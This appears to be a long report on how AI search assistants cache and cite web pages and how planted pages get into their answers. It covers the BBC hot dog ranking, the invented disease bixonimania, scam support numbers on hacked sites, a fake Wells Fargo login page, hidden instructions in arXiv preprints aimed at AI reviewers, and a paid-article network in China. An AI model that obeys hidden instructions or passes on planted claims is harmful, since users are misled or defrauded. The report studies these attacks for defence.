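The researchers also tested 90 busy homepages. Anthropic used a copy more than an hour old in 65% of the answers and more than a week old in 7%. The other services do not report when they fetched a page, so the researchers could not reliably tell an outdated answer from a misquotation. None of the services shows ordinary users the age of its copy.

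### One user's copy in another user's answer

Stored copies matter more when an assistant shares them between users. In every completed API trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered a question from one account with a page they had fetched for another. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat did the same in all three runs, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini's app reused a page only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time. The last question about each page came about 14 minutes after the first, so the app results do not show how long the copies last.

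When answers share a stored copy of a page, one early question can affect the answers to many later ones. The site's owner also has little idea how far a false statement has spread, because the log shows one request no matter how many answers use the copy.

### Instructions that services ignore

A website's server can already limit the reuse of old copies by sending a Cache-Control header with each page. The header contains instructions for the browser that visitors don't see. The value `no-store` forbids keeping a copy, `no-cache` requires checking with the site before each reuse, and `max-age=60` allows reuse for 60 seconds.

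Chen and colleagues tried 19 header settings and asked about each page again at intervals of up to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about half an hour regardless of the header, and xAI reused every page throughout. Anthropic also ignored the headers until mid-October 2026. From October 17, it refetched `no-store` pages for every question but still reused pages with the other settings. The change was incomplete, because the ten-day-old NIST copy came from an address that sends `no-store`. The team set each page's header before the first question, so the tests do not show whether adding `no-store` along with a correction would make a service discard a copy it already holds.

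A service could also check its copy as a browser can, by asking the server whether the page has changed since a given date and downloading it only if it has. None of the three API services made such a request. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, tested a cache that checks whether stored material is likely to be current before reusing it. It saved 97% of search calls, with a 0.1% error rate from old material. A cache that only applied a time limit saved 72%, with a 14.9% error rate. These figures come from experiments outside any commercial service, but they suggest that vendors could serve outdated text far less often and still save search calls.

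Users who suspect that an assistant is reading an old copy of a page can try adding a meaningless item, such as "x=1", to the query part of the page's address. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all fetched a page afresh when the team did this.

### Remembered failures

The services also stored errors. The team gave the services new addresses that returned an error, repaired the pages after the first question, and asked again. Anthropic never requested the repaired pages during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and kept describing them as broken. OpenAI sent no request for about 25 minutes, then fetched the repaired pages, but in 70% of those trials its answer still quoted the original error. xAI picked up repairs promptly, except for pages that had returned "404 Not Found".

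This can delay a correction. If a publisher posts a correction at a new address and someone asks Claude about it during a brief outage, Claude may treat the correction as unavailable for the rest of the day, while a stored copy of the original false page remains available.

### A false page over one day

Suppose a blogger publishes a false claim on a new HTML page that sends no Cache-Control header. At 9:00 on Monday, one user gives an assistant the page's address and asks about it. The blogger corrects the page at 10:00. Other users of the same service then ask about the same address at 10:15, at 16:00 and at 8:00 on Tuesday. The measurements imply roughly these answers:

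| Time of question | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | False | False | False | False |
| Monday 10:15 | Corrected | More likely false than corrected | False | False |
| Monday 16:00 | Corrected | Probably corrected | False | False |
| Tuesday 8:00 | Corrected | Probably corrected | False | False |

While a page is too new for Google's index, Google fetches it again for each question, so the correction lag is close to zero. Once an indexed copy exists, Google's tool uses that instead.

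At 10:15 OpenAI's copy is 75 minutes old, and the service downloads the corrected page, but the user who asked still has about a 60% chance of getting the false version. If the download refreshes the copy for the next question, the user who asks at 16:00 gets the correction. The result would be worse if somebody had also asked at 9:50, because OpenAI would have saved the false page again ten minutes before the correction.

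xAI's copy lasts for a day or more, but probably not beyond 32 or 33 hours, which gives a correction lag of about 23 to 32 hours. Anthropic's copy of an HTML page lasts for more than three days, so its correction lag exceeds 71 hours. With `no-store` in place from the start, Anthropic would probably have given the corrected version at 10:15. The header would have changed nothing at OpenAI or xAI.

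If nobody had asked at 9:00 or at any other time before the correction, none of the services would have had a false copy to reuse. The false version was online for only an hour, but a single question in that hour could keep it in other people's answers for days. Stored copies can also hide a deliberate edit that makes a harmless page false after a service has read it.

### Finding a page and fetching it

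Every question in these tests included the page's address, so Chen and colleagues measured what a service does once it has a link. They did not measure how long a search engine takes to discover a new page or detect a change to an old one. A user who asks a general question also depends on the search engine, and may get its old summary even when a live fetch would return the corrected page.

The figures may also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic's change in mid-October shows. A 2026 audit by Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that ChatGPT and Claude reused pages for only about 10 to 15 minutes. This differs from the figures above, possibly because the assistants changed over time or because the studies tested different products.

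### How soon crawlers visit a new page

Server logs can also show when a company's crawler first reaches a page, but the published evidence comes from a few sites, with results ranging from minutes to days. The marketing newsletter Growth Memo describes a test in which Yesilyurt put a large AI-written site on a new domain. GPTBot found it within minutes and then requested about one page per second for hours. Yesilyurt checked the visitors' network addresses against OpenAI's published list, which rules out an impostor. But GPTBot collects pages for training, so its visits are weak evidence of how soon a page could appear in a search-based answer. In the Abu Dhabi study, Guerra and colleagues waited ten days to see AI companies' crawlers on a well-established domain.

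Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) studied many more pages but asked a different question. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, they examined four weeks of logs from their company's site, Glasp, which has a page for each of many YouTube videos. They looked at tens of thousands of pages that ChatGPT had fetched for its users. For 57.8% of them, the log showed no visit from Google's or Bing's search crawler in the 28 days before the first fetch of the study period. (For pages fetched early in the period, the log covered only the previous 21 to 27 days.) They call the result exploratory, partly because they had seen similar figures in earlier data before setting their hypothesis.

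Given the missing visits, any copy from those two crawlers was at least three weeks old when ChatGPT fetched the page. The search indexes could still have held the pages, since a crawler could have stored them months earlier. On a little-visited site like this one, a correction could take that long to reach the index, so a live fetch may be the only way for it to reach an answer sooner. Crawlers probably return to a busy news site much more often.

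## Audits of the age and openness of the pages assistants cite

Planted pages show how an assistant treats a subject that nobody else has written about. To learn what assistants cite on ordinary subjects, researchers run audits, in which they ask realistic questions, collect the links in the answers and describe the linked pages. An audit can show how often real products cite recent pages or sites where anyone can post, but not whether a page is false, whether somebody planted it, or whether the assistant chose it because it was new.

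Most of the figures on the age of cited pages come from companies that sell search marketing. Ahrefs and Profound sell software that tracks AI citations, Seer Interactive is a marketing agency, and Discovered Labs tracks citations for business-software companies. Their samples are very large, but the companies all benefit when clients believe that staying visible in AI answers takes constant work.

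### The age of cited pages

*New Study* (Law, 2025), an Ahrefs audit from July 2025, covers about 17 million web addresses. It compares pages that AI products had cited with pages in Google's ordinary results. Law treated the day Ahrefs' crawler first found a page as its publication date and took the date of its last update from another Ahrefs database.

| | Average days since publication | Average days since last update |
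|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews (top three links) | 1,432 | 1,067 |
| Google's ordinary results | 1,416 | 1,047 |
| Perplexity | 1,166 | 993 |
| Gemini | 1,118 | 831 |
| Copilot | 1,056 | 865 |
| ChatGPT (references in the text) | 1,023 | 865 |
| ChatGPT (citations) | 958 | 989 |

The five rows for Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT average 1,064 days, about a quarter less than the figure for Google's ordinary results. Small differences in the table mean little. In the last row, the average update date is earlier than the average publication date, which is impossible if both sets of dates are correct and cover the same pages. A crawler may also find a page years after it went online, which makes an old page look new.

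An average measured in years also barely reflects citations of pages that are hours old. Suppose the pages an assistant cites are 1,000 days old on average, and the assistant then replaces one in a hundred with a page published that morning. The average falls by only ten days, although many users would see an answer based on a page nobody has had time to check.

*Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, also for Ahrefs (Linehan, 2026), found that the median age of pages ChatGPT cited from its general search results was about 500 days. Linehan took the drop from 958 days as a sign that ChatGPT now cites younger pages. But the earlier figure was an average, which is more sensitive than a median to a few very old pages, so much of the drop may come from the change of measure.

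In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) found that assistants cited even younger pages. Their company, Discovered Labs, collected about 2.1 million citations over six months, using questions written for 19 business-software companies. Among the about 101,000 observations with usable dates, the median cited page was 5.1 months old for Claude, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. The gap between Claude and ChatGPT was much wider for pages about prices, where the medians were 3.3 and 14 months.

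The age of cited pages can depend even more on the subject of the question than on the assistant. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, put 614 questions to the web and app versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen. The median cited page was 18 days old for the most time-sensitive questions, 52 for moderately time-sensitive ones and 101 for the rest. Of the pages cited for the most time-sensitive questions, 61% were no more than 30 days old, compared with 32% of all cited pages.

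Zhen and colleagues could date only about 63% of the citations, and every audit has to do something about undated pages. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), which compares Claude, GPT-4o and Perplexity with Google on electronics and cars, uses this adjustment:

adjusted freshness = coverage × average of 1 ÷ (1 + age in days)

Coverage is the share of pages with a date, and the average score includes only those pages. Multiplying the two is the same as averaging over all the pages and giving each undated page a zero, as if it were infinitely old. An assistant that cites many new but undated pages would therefore look less fresh than it is. The overall score also depends heavily on the newest pages, since a page from today scores 1 and a page from 99 days ago scores 0.01.

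### Last updated and first published

Seer Interactive's *Study* (2026) examined pages that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had cited between March and June 2026 in answers relevant to four of the agency's clients: a pet retailer, a holiday-rental marketplace, an energy supplier and a bank. The agency kept only pages with at least three citations, and searched each page's structured data, the site's sitemap and the server's headers for the date the page last changed. It found dates for 7,683 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Three-quarters of these had changed within the past year, though this result depends heavily on the choice of date.

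Seer could also find the original publication date for 4,124 pages. Of these, 72% were less than a year old when measured from their last update, but only 42% were when measured from first publication. Sixteen percent were first published more than five years earlier.

An audit that dates pages by their last update counts a recently revised old page as new. A typical case is the old laptop buying guide described in Ahrefs' *67% of ChatGPT’s Top 1,000 Citations Are Off-Limits to Marketers*. Its publisher had recently added two new models, but readers may have had years to find mistakes in most of the guide. The site itself also supplies the update date, so a publisher can change it without changing the text. Law notes that Google has warned against doing this.

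A page's first publication date is the right one for studying uptake delay, while the date of its last update is more relevant to the correction lag. The last update also matters for security, because an audit based on publication dates would miss a false sentence that someone added later to an old, trusted page.

Seer also found that pages cited in all four months had last been updated a median of about six months earlier, compared with two months for pages cited in only one. The agency concludes that new material gets a brief spike of citations, while established pages keep being cited. The difference may be partly due to timing, since an assistant can't cite a page in March if it was published in June.

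### Time to first citation

These ages don't measure uptake delay. If a page is 500 days old when an auditor finds it in an answer, an assistant may have first cited it on day 1 or day 499. Measuring the delay requires following pages from the day they go online.

The best-known figure for how quickly assistants cite new pages is Profound's median of 6.81 days to a first citation by ChatGPT or Claude. Profound's Josh Blyskal reported it on LinkedIn in May 2026, according to Known & Cited's *AI cites you in 6.81 days, if everything else is already working*. The data covered about 900 new marketing pages over about 60 days, and 90% of the pages had been cited within 37 days.

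The newsletter Ephemeral points out that the figures cover only the 900 pages that eventually received a citation. If Profound had followed 1,000 new pages to get those 900, 81% of the 1,000 would have had a citation by day 37, but the share would have been 27% if it had followed 3,000. The median among the cited pages would be 6.81 days in both cases.

The 60-day window probably shortens the median too. A page that went online ten days before the window closed could enter the data only if it was first cited within those ten days. But the delay also includes the wait for someone to ask a relevant question, which the Fudan team kept short by asking about its test pages every day.

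Others repeated the number without these conditions. Known & Cited, which sells visibility reports, told readers that something was wrong with any page that had no citation by day 37. VaynerMedia's *90% of your brands content is cited in AI* presents 6.8 days as the median time from publication to citation by an AI engine, without mentioning that the figure leaves out uncited pages.

*Time-to-first-citation* (Ho, 2026), an article from a small search-marketing firm, reports that new pages on 19 client sites took a median of 11 days to reach Google's AI Overviews, and that about 18% were not cited within 90 days. The article describes measurements from April and appeared on May 4, so it is unclear how the firm followed new pages for 90 days.

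Profound's *Citation Decay* also states that half of the content answer engines cite is less than 13 weeks old, but it gives no method for dating that content. The tool it advertises records the first day an assistant cited each page, but scores only pages that have been citable for at least 28 days and have at least five citations. Its scores would therefore leave out a false page that appeared in a few answers and vanished within a week.

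### Why age alone does not reveal a preference

Even perfect dates would not show that an assistant favors new pages. Suppose the web holds 100 equally relevant pages about a home battery, 20 of them new and 80 old, and an assistant is four times as likely to cite any given new page as any given old one. The new pages then receive this share of citations:

(20 × 4) ÷ (20 × 4 + 80 × 1) = 50%

Now suppose the assistant has no preference, but the manufacturer has just recalled the battery and 60 more new pages have appeared. There are now 80 new pages and 80 old ones, so the new ones again receive half of the citations. If the ages within each group also match those in the first case, an auditor sees the same age distribution in both cases.

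A planted page would get 2.5% of the citations with the preference but about 0.6% with the surge, because it would compete with 79 other new pages.

To separate the two, an auditor needs to know which pages the assistant could have chosen. Law's comparison with Google's ordinary results is a rough substitute, but Google's ranking also favors some pages over others. Linehan came closer by comparing the pages ChatGPT cited with those its search returned but it did not cite. In general search results, the cited pages were older than the uncited ones, which were mostly very new. In news results, the cited pages were newer than the uncited ones. ChatGPT may therefore favor new pages for news but not in general, although its search system could already have favored new pages when selecting which results to return. Also, only 34% of the cited search results and 49% of the uncited ones had a publication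 date.

Moore and Dunne compared pages within the same websites. Older pages received more citations before April 2026 but fewer in April, and Moore and Dunne treat the effect of age as unreliable. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) describes a design that tracks the same questions daily for 90 days and replays them through the engines' developer versions to observe the searches and ranked pages, which the answers do not show. The most direct test, changing only a page's date, requires a laboratory.

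### Grading sites by how hard they are to publish on

The age of a page matters less if only a government department could have published it. Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, grade each citation by its *content-injection barrier*, the practical difficulty of placing material on that kind of site. Their study concerns questions about political parties, and uses five grades:

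- **Primary:** the official sites of the party in the question.
- **Opponent:** the sites of rival parties.
- **Low barrier:** platforms where users post freely, and sites that people run themselves.
- **Medium barrier:** news media and other organizations with an editorial process.
- **High barrier:** academic and government sites.

The researchers first checked each address against a list of party sites. For addresses not on the list, two AI models with web search identified the type of publisher from the address and the domain's registration record. The researchers decided the cases where the models disagreed.

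One audit tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2026 with web search on. The researchers asked 33 questions about each of five American and eight Japanese political parties, such as what the party's position is on economic regulation. They asked every question as three users: one with no political knowledge, a well-informed conservative and a well-informed progressive. This produced 3,861 answers.

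Low-barrier sites made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's citations in either country, compared with 12.9% of Gemini's in the United States and 17.2% in Japan. GPT-5 mostly cited the parties' own sites (67.2% in the United States and 83.1% in Japan), while Claude mostly cited medium-barrier sites in the United States (59.3%). The invented users' politics made almost no difference to these shares.

Counting links overstates the influence of low-barrier pages. In Japan, these pages made up 17.2% of Gemini's citations, but only 9.8% when the researchers weighted each citation by the amount of answer text attached to it.

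In the United States, the party in the question made a large difference:

| | Party's own sites: Republicans | Party's own sites: other four parties | Medium-barrier sites: Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude | 0.9% | 21.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 19.8% | 58.5% |

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to planted material, but this doesn't follow for GPT-5. About 68% of its citations on the Republicans fell outside the two groups in the table, and since it hardly used low-barrier sites, nearly all of these must have been government, academic or rival-party pages, where outsiders can't easily post. The study also compares one governing party with a group that includes the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties, which get much less press coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of being in power from the effect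 of being widely written about.

The study grades sites by type of publisher, while the Fudan team tested access by trying to open accounts and post. This difference matters most for preprints, which are research papers posted before peer review. The study grades all academic sites as high barrier, though it acknowledges that a preprint is easier to publish than a journal article. It also did not look for planted pages, so Gemini's 12.9% measures the opportunity for attackers, not how often they deceived Gemini.

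### Forums, wikis, preprints and blogs

Other audits count citations to particular kinds of open site, and the results differ widely between assistants. The *AI Search Index* from cloro, a company that tracks AI search, reports that YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms receive 19% of the citations in Google's AI Mode, 12% of Perplexity's and under 2% of ChatGPT's. Muck Rack's *2026 AI“阅读习惯”洞察报告* (2026), a Chinese version of its report on more than 25 million links, ranks Reddit as Gemini's most-cited site. In the same study, ChatGPT cited Reddit 16 times and Claude never cited it.

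An assistant may use a forum that it rarely cites. Linehan found that ChatGPT has a separate channel for Reddit, which returned more than 16 million links in the sample, and that ChatGPT cited 1.93% of them. Linehan believes that ChatGPT uses Reddit to understand a topic and then credits other sites, but it may never have opened many of the Reddit links.

These shares can also change within weeks. MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month* reports Profound data, apparently from the summer of 2025, on citations in ChatGPT. Reddit's citations rose 87% after late July, to more than 10% of the total, and Wikipedia's rose 62% from their July low, to almost 13%. Attackers and defenders who rely on last year's audit may therefore focus on sites the assistant no longer uses.

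The evidence on LinkedIn conflicts. Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (March 2026) cited Profound data showing that LinkedIn's citation frequency had doubled since November and that it was the most cited site for professional questions. Users' posts, articles and newsletters made up 35% of LinkedIn citations in ChatGPT. But in Moore and Dunne's data, Google's AI Overviews supplied 96.6% of the citations to LinkedIn, and Gemini supplied none. Both audits concern business subjects, so the choice of questions or the dates of collection must strongly affect the results.

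For the academic audit *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Wikipedia was the most-cited site, with 3.6% of all citations, followed by Reddit with 1.6% and YouTube with 0.5%. These shares are small because the citations were spread across 7,675 sites, 59% of which appeared only once. Profound counted conversations instead of links, and found Wikipedia in about one in six ChatGPT conversations that had any citations. For the four Chinese assistants, Zhen and colleagues found that 5.7% of citations went to encyclopedias and 16.4% to social media and independent creators combined.

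Preprints are harder to assess, because none of these audits reports their share for each assistant. No preprint server was among the 25 most-cited sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, although several journal publishers were. Linehan found that ChatGPT also has a channel for academic sources such as the preprint server arXiv. It cited only 0.4% of the 185,337 links from that channel, but preprints can also come through ordinary search, so their share of citations may be higher than this figure suggests.

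Personal blogs have the same problem. Seer classes half of the cited pages it examined as "blogs and guides", but this includes company blogs and professional travel guides. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) measures popularity instead. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 89% were among the million most visited, compared with 81% to 86% for five AI search products. AI search therefore draws on less popular sites somewhat more often, but a site's popularity is a poor guide to whether anyone can publish there. Anyone can post on Reddit, which is very popular, but outsiders can't publish on a county health department's site, which has few visitors.

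### AI-written sources

Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the 19,154 cited pages they could download through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged about 16% of them. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by humans but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated.

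The audit shows that assistants often cite text that someone could have produced in minutes. It did not check the pages' claims, and an AI-written page isn't necessarily false. Pangram flagged as AI-written all 62 cited pages from one environmental site, iere.org, and Copilot made 55 of the citations to them. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-written pages. The rest came from about 1,700 less-cited sites, most of which had only one or two such pages in the sample.

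## Documented cases on blogs, preprint servers and wikis, and in scams and propaganda

Audits that count links to blogs and forums don't show whether anyone planted the linked pages. Some pages are known to have been planted, because the person responsible later described doing it or because investigators traced the page to a paid campaign. These cases also show what happens to a false claim after journalists expose it. Their weakness is that the people involved rarely recorded exactly when an assistant first repeated the claim.

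### A hot dog ranking on a personal site

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a false page for his personal website, as he describes in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. The page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put Germain first, based on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google was repeating the ranking in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, and ChatGPT repeated it too.

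Claude did not, and Germain says that it "wasn't fooled", but Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* allows that it may just have been slower. Claude might have read the page and rejected it, or its search might never have returned the page. The answers alone don't show which happened. For the same reason, it is hard to say why Claude ignored the invented paperweight company's website in the Ahrefs test.

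Some answers included a note that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the page saying that it was not satire, and for a while the assistants seemed to take it more seriously. He didn't run a comparison, so the change could have been due to chance. If the edit caused the change, the assistants were relying on a page's own statement that it was reliable.

Germain also published a list of traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. The host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for it while interviewing him, and Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers.

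The BBC published Germain's article on February 18. The hot dog claim then faded unevenly:

- When Gizmodo tried, Google's AI Overview no longer mentioned Germain and reported that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT first made up a podium of other real journalists. After more questions, it called the original page misleading or humorous and linked to it.
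- In a check that eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) published on February 23, Gemini described the page as satirical.
- On the night of February 23, the claim still appeared in Google's AI Overview, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

Differences in question wording may explain some of this disagreement. The case does not give a correction lag in the usual sense, because these checks were made after the page was exposed, not after it was deleted. To answer correctly, an assistant had to use the news coverage about the page, and at least one of Google's answers did not use it five days after the BBC article.

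### Why a personal site was enough

Other self-hosted pages did much worse, including the Fudan team's 40 WordPress posts and the Abu Dhabi pages that nobody had submitted to Google.

Germain put his new page on a site he already had, which may have helped it reach AI answers quickly. He says the site gets little traffic, but a search engine can revisit a site regularly even if few people read it. Pages on an old domain also did best in the Abu Dhabi study. Germain doesn't report the site's age or whether he submitted the page to Google, so this part of the explanation is an inference.

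The page also had no competition. Gizmodo found that Google's record of search interest in the topic was a flat line, and no other page ranked technology journalists by their appetite for hot dogs. Germain's question closely matched the page's title. The Fudan team's WordPress posts, by contrast, described real travel destinations, so they had to compete with existing travel pages and with the team's own article on a favored site. A personal site therefore seems to be enough when search engines already visit it and no other page answers the question.

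A failed imitation supports the point about competition. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider saw Germain's article and published a rival ranking, based on a supposed later contest in Paris, with herself in first place. The assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain told Scientific American that the likely reason was the BBC article and several blog posts, which had repeated his claim while explaining that it was false. The data void had closed by then, so Notopoulos's page had to compete with that coverage. Her page may also have failed for a simpler reason, such as not being in the index yet.

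### Bixonimania

Germain wanted to be caught quickly. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, left a false claim in place for two years. Her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens, and published material about it on a blogging platform and a preprint server. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarizes the case, drawing on an investigation by the journal Nature. The main dates are:

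- **March 16, 2024:** the first of two blog posts appears on Medium.
- **April 26, 2024:** the first preprint appears on Preprints.org.
- **April 2024:** Microsoft's Copilot calls bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributes it to blue light. ChatGPT tells users whether their symptoms fit.
- **May 6, 2024:** the second preprint appears.
- **March 30, 2026:** the medical journal Cureus retracts a paper that had cited one of the preprints.
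- **April 2026:** Nature publishes its investigation, and the server removes both preprints.

The preprints contained many warnings that they were fake. The lead author's surname was based on a word for "loser", the university and its city did not exist, and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise. The text also stated that the whole paper was made up. An assistant that read only an abstract or a search engine's snippet would have missed most of these warnings, as would an author who copied the reference without opening the paper.

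#### Search or training

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text from the web gets into a language model. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training. *Bixonimania*, published by aicentral, also describes the case as training data contamination.

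The first answers are unlikely to have come from training data, because the earliest blog post was at most 45 days old at the end of April 2024. That is normally too little time for training, but plenty for search. Osmanovic Thunström also recalls noticing "immediately" that the chatbots had picked up the material, and mentions in passing that they can take information from the internet in real time. If the April answers relied on the first preprint, the chatbots picked it up within four days, but the answers may have relied only on the blog posts.

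A chatbot can also make up a definition for a word it doesn't know. This could explain some answers to questions that mentioned both the name and blue light, but it can't explain answers that gave the name to someone who had only described symptoms.

By 2025, developers had had time to release models trained on pages from spring 2024, so later answers could plausibly have come from what the model learned in training, from a search or from both. Researchers could have told these sources apart by asking each question with search on and off, and by recording the model version and any links. Neither Osmanovic Thunström's account nor aicentral's describes such a test.

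#### Reach and correction

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when a user described red eyelids, the chatbots usually suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first. They brought up the invented disease, bixonimania, only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The pages on real eye conditions evidently limited the damage, but not for people who asked about bixonimania by name.

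Nobody knows how many patients saw the name. A viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with it, but aicentral points out that this number is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day. We also know only the month of the first answer, not the exact date.

The Cureus paper made the claim harder to check because it described bixonimania as an emerging condition and cited the preprint. An assistant looking for a second source could have found this one in a peer-reviewed journal, though it only repeated the preprint's claim. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made the chatbots more confident, but she gives no measurement of this.

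After Nature's article, several AI systems began giving corrected answers. The preprints were removed the same month, so it is unclear whether the article or the removal mattered more. An assistant that finds the article can explain the hoax, whereas removing the preprints provides no evidence that the disease is fake. Removal also does not affect a model already trained on them.

### The missing wiki case

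No documented case appears to record both when someone made a false edit to a wiki and when an AI assistant first repeated it. Wikis should provide the best-timed cases, because their page histories usually record each edit to the minute. But people usually notice a false answer too late to find out when the assistant began giving it.

Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia article, which describes it as a hoax. Here a wiki helps with a correction, since anyone who asks about the word can get an answer based on a page that explains what happened.

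### Scam numbers and hidden instructions

Scammers don't eventually admit to their hoaxes as journalists and academics do, so investigators have to work backwards from a suspicious answer. In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape (2025) reported a campaign that led assistants to give out scammers' phone numbers as those of airline support and reservation desks. The scammers had planted the numbers on hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. According to Gizmodo, the numbers turned up in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and callers reached the scammers. Another set of false support contacts, known as Dark Sourcery, became public in September 2026.

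The hacked sites matter because outsiders normally can't publish there. A government or university page would count as high barrier in Mochizuki and Noguchi's audit, and a system that trusts such sites would give the planted number more weight.

Aurascape, which sells protection against this sort of attack, believes the campaign is the first of its kind. Its report does not establish how soon the numbers reached an answer or how many people called them. A wrong number alone is weak evidence of an attack. In Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode supplied a number in 99% of cases when asked for one, and ChatGPT in 97%. Since the assistants almost never declined, many of the wrong numbers were probably ordinary mistakes. To show that somebody planted a number, an investigator has to find it on a page the assistant used.

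Fraudsters can also plant an entire website. The security company Netcraft reported in July 2025 that Perplexity, when asked for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, first suggested a fake page. Fraudsters had built it on Google Sites, a free service open to anyone with an account.

All of these are false evidence, but public pages also contain indirect prompt injections. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found 17 arXiv preprints from 14 institutions with instructions, hidden in white or tiny type, asking AI reviewers for favorable reviews. A co-author of one paper promised to withdraw it. The case shows that hidden text can get onto a preprint server and stay there until somebody looks for it. The instructions were aimed at referees who hand their work to a chatbot, so the case isn't evidence that similar text would affect a search-augmented assistant.

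### A network of paid articles

Scams are a small part of the planted material researchers have traced. Much more of it is advertising, like the kind Liu and colleagues bought for $14. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one commercial network in China and then checked whether assistants cited it.

The team started by paying a GEO vendor to promote an invented company. This revealed two accounts that were certainly publishing paid articles. The team collected the names of other clients from those accounts' articles and searched for the names on three platforms: Bilibili, Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. It accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of these conditions:

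- It promoted several clients.
- Its titles matched or closely resembled another account's titles for the same client.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts doing so.

The team found more client names in the accepted accounts and continued the search. By October 2026 it had found 3,755 accounts. It analyzed 1,985 of them, which had published an estimated 466,357 paid articles, mostly for ordinary products and services such as bicycles, cat food and exam courses.

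These totals are uncertain in both directions. A manual check of 72 accounts found that 60 of the 65 the rule had accepted (92%) belonged to the network, but so did 90% of the whole sample. The rule rejected only two of the seven accounts that did not belong, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven is too few to show how well it excludes ordinary accounts. The search also missed part of the network, because it could find only accounts that used a known client's name in a title.

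#### Articles without readers

The accounts have almost no human audience, so their articles depend on search engines and assistants to find them. The median Bilibili account has nine followers, and 68% of the core accounts there published a paid article as their first post.

The core Bilibili accounts' paid articles changed form as Chinese assistants added web search. Ranked lists, with titles such as "which brand of liver-support tablets is best", grew from 16% of these articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. In 2026, half of the list titles included the year, which makes a page look current.

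In one campaign, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles since June 2024 naming the client, a bicycle maker. Many describe a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the client as king. Baidu's Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers when the team asked it to rank road-bike brands. Gemini repeated it from a Bilibili article. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

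#### What the assistants cited

The team put ten questions to nine assistants in October 2026, in most cases three times each. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations in categories that the network's articles target. The assistants' answers to those nine cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. How many of the pages came from the network depends on the definition:

| Pages counted as coming from the network | Share of cited pages |
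|---|---|
| Written by a known network account | 4.5% |
| Also counting apparent copies on other sites and pages with a network account's byline | 7.2% |
| Also counting every page that names the client | 20% |

The last figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine news and reviews. The team modeled its questions on the network's titles, so even the lower figures would probably fall if it asked about products in general.

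Wenxin cited the network most, with 18% of its cited pages coming directly from network accounts. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and Wenxin drew 27% of its citations from Baijiahao. None of ChatGPT's cited pages came directly from a known account, though 16% named a client. The ChatGPT results come from versions of GPT-4o, which was old by October 2026, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's current products.

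In a separate test of 14 clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68%. This doesn't show that the articles worked, because some of the clients are known for other reasons. Clients that published more were no more likely to appear. The answers named the client at least 79% of the time in five categories and at most 17% of the time in four others. Tang and colleagues could not explain the difference. Although the network defended a stock-advice company, 19 of 25 answers about the company mentioned that regulators had penalized it.

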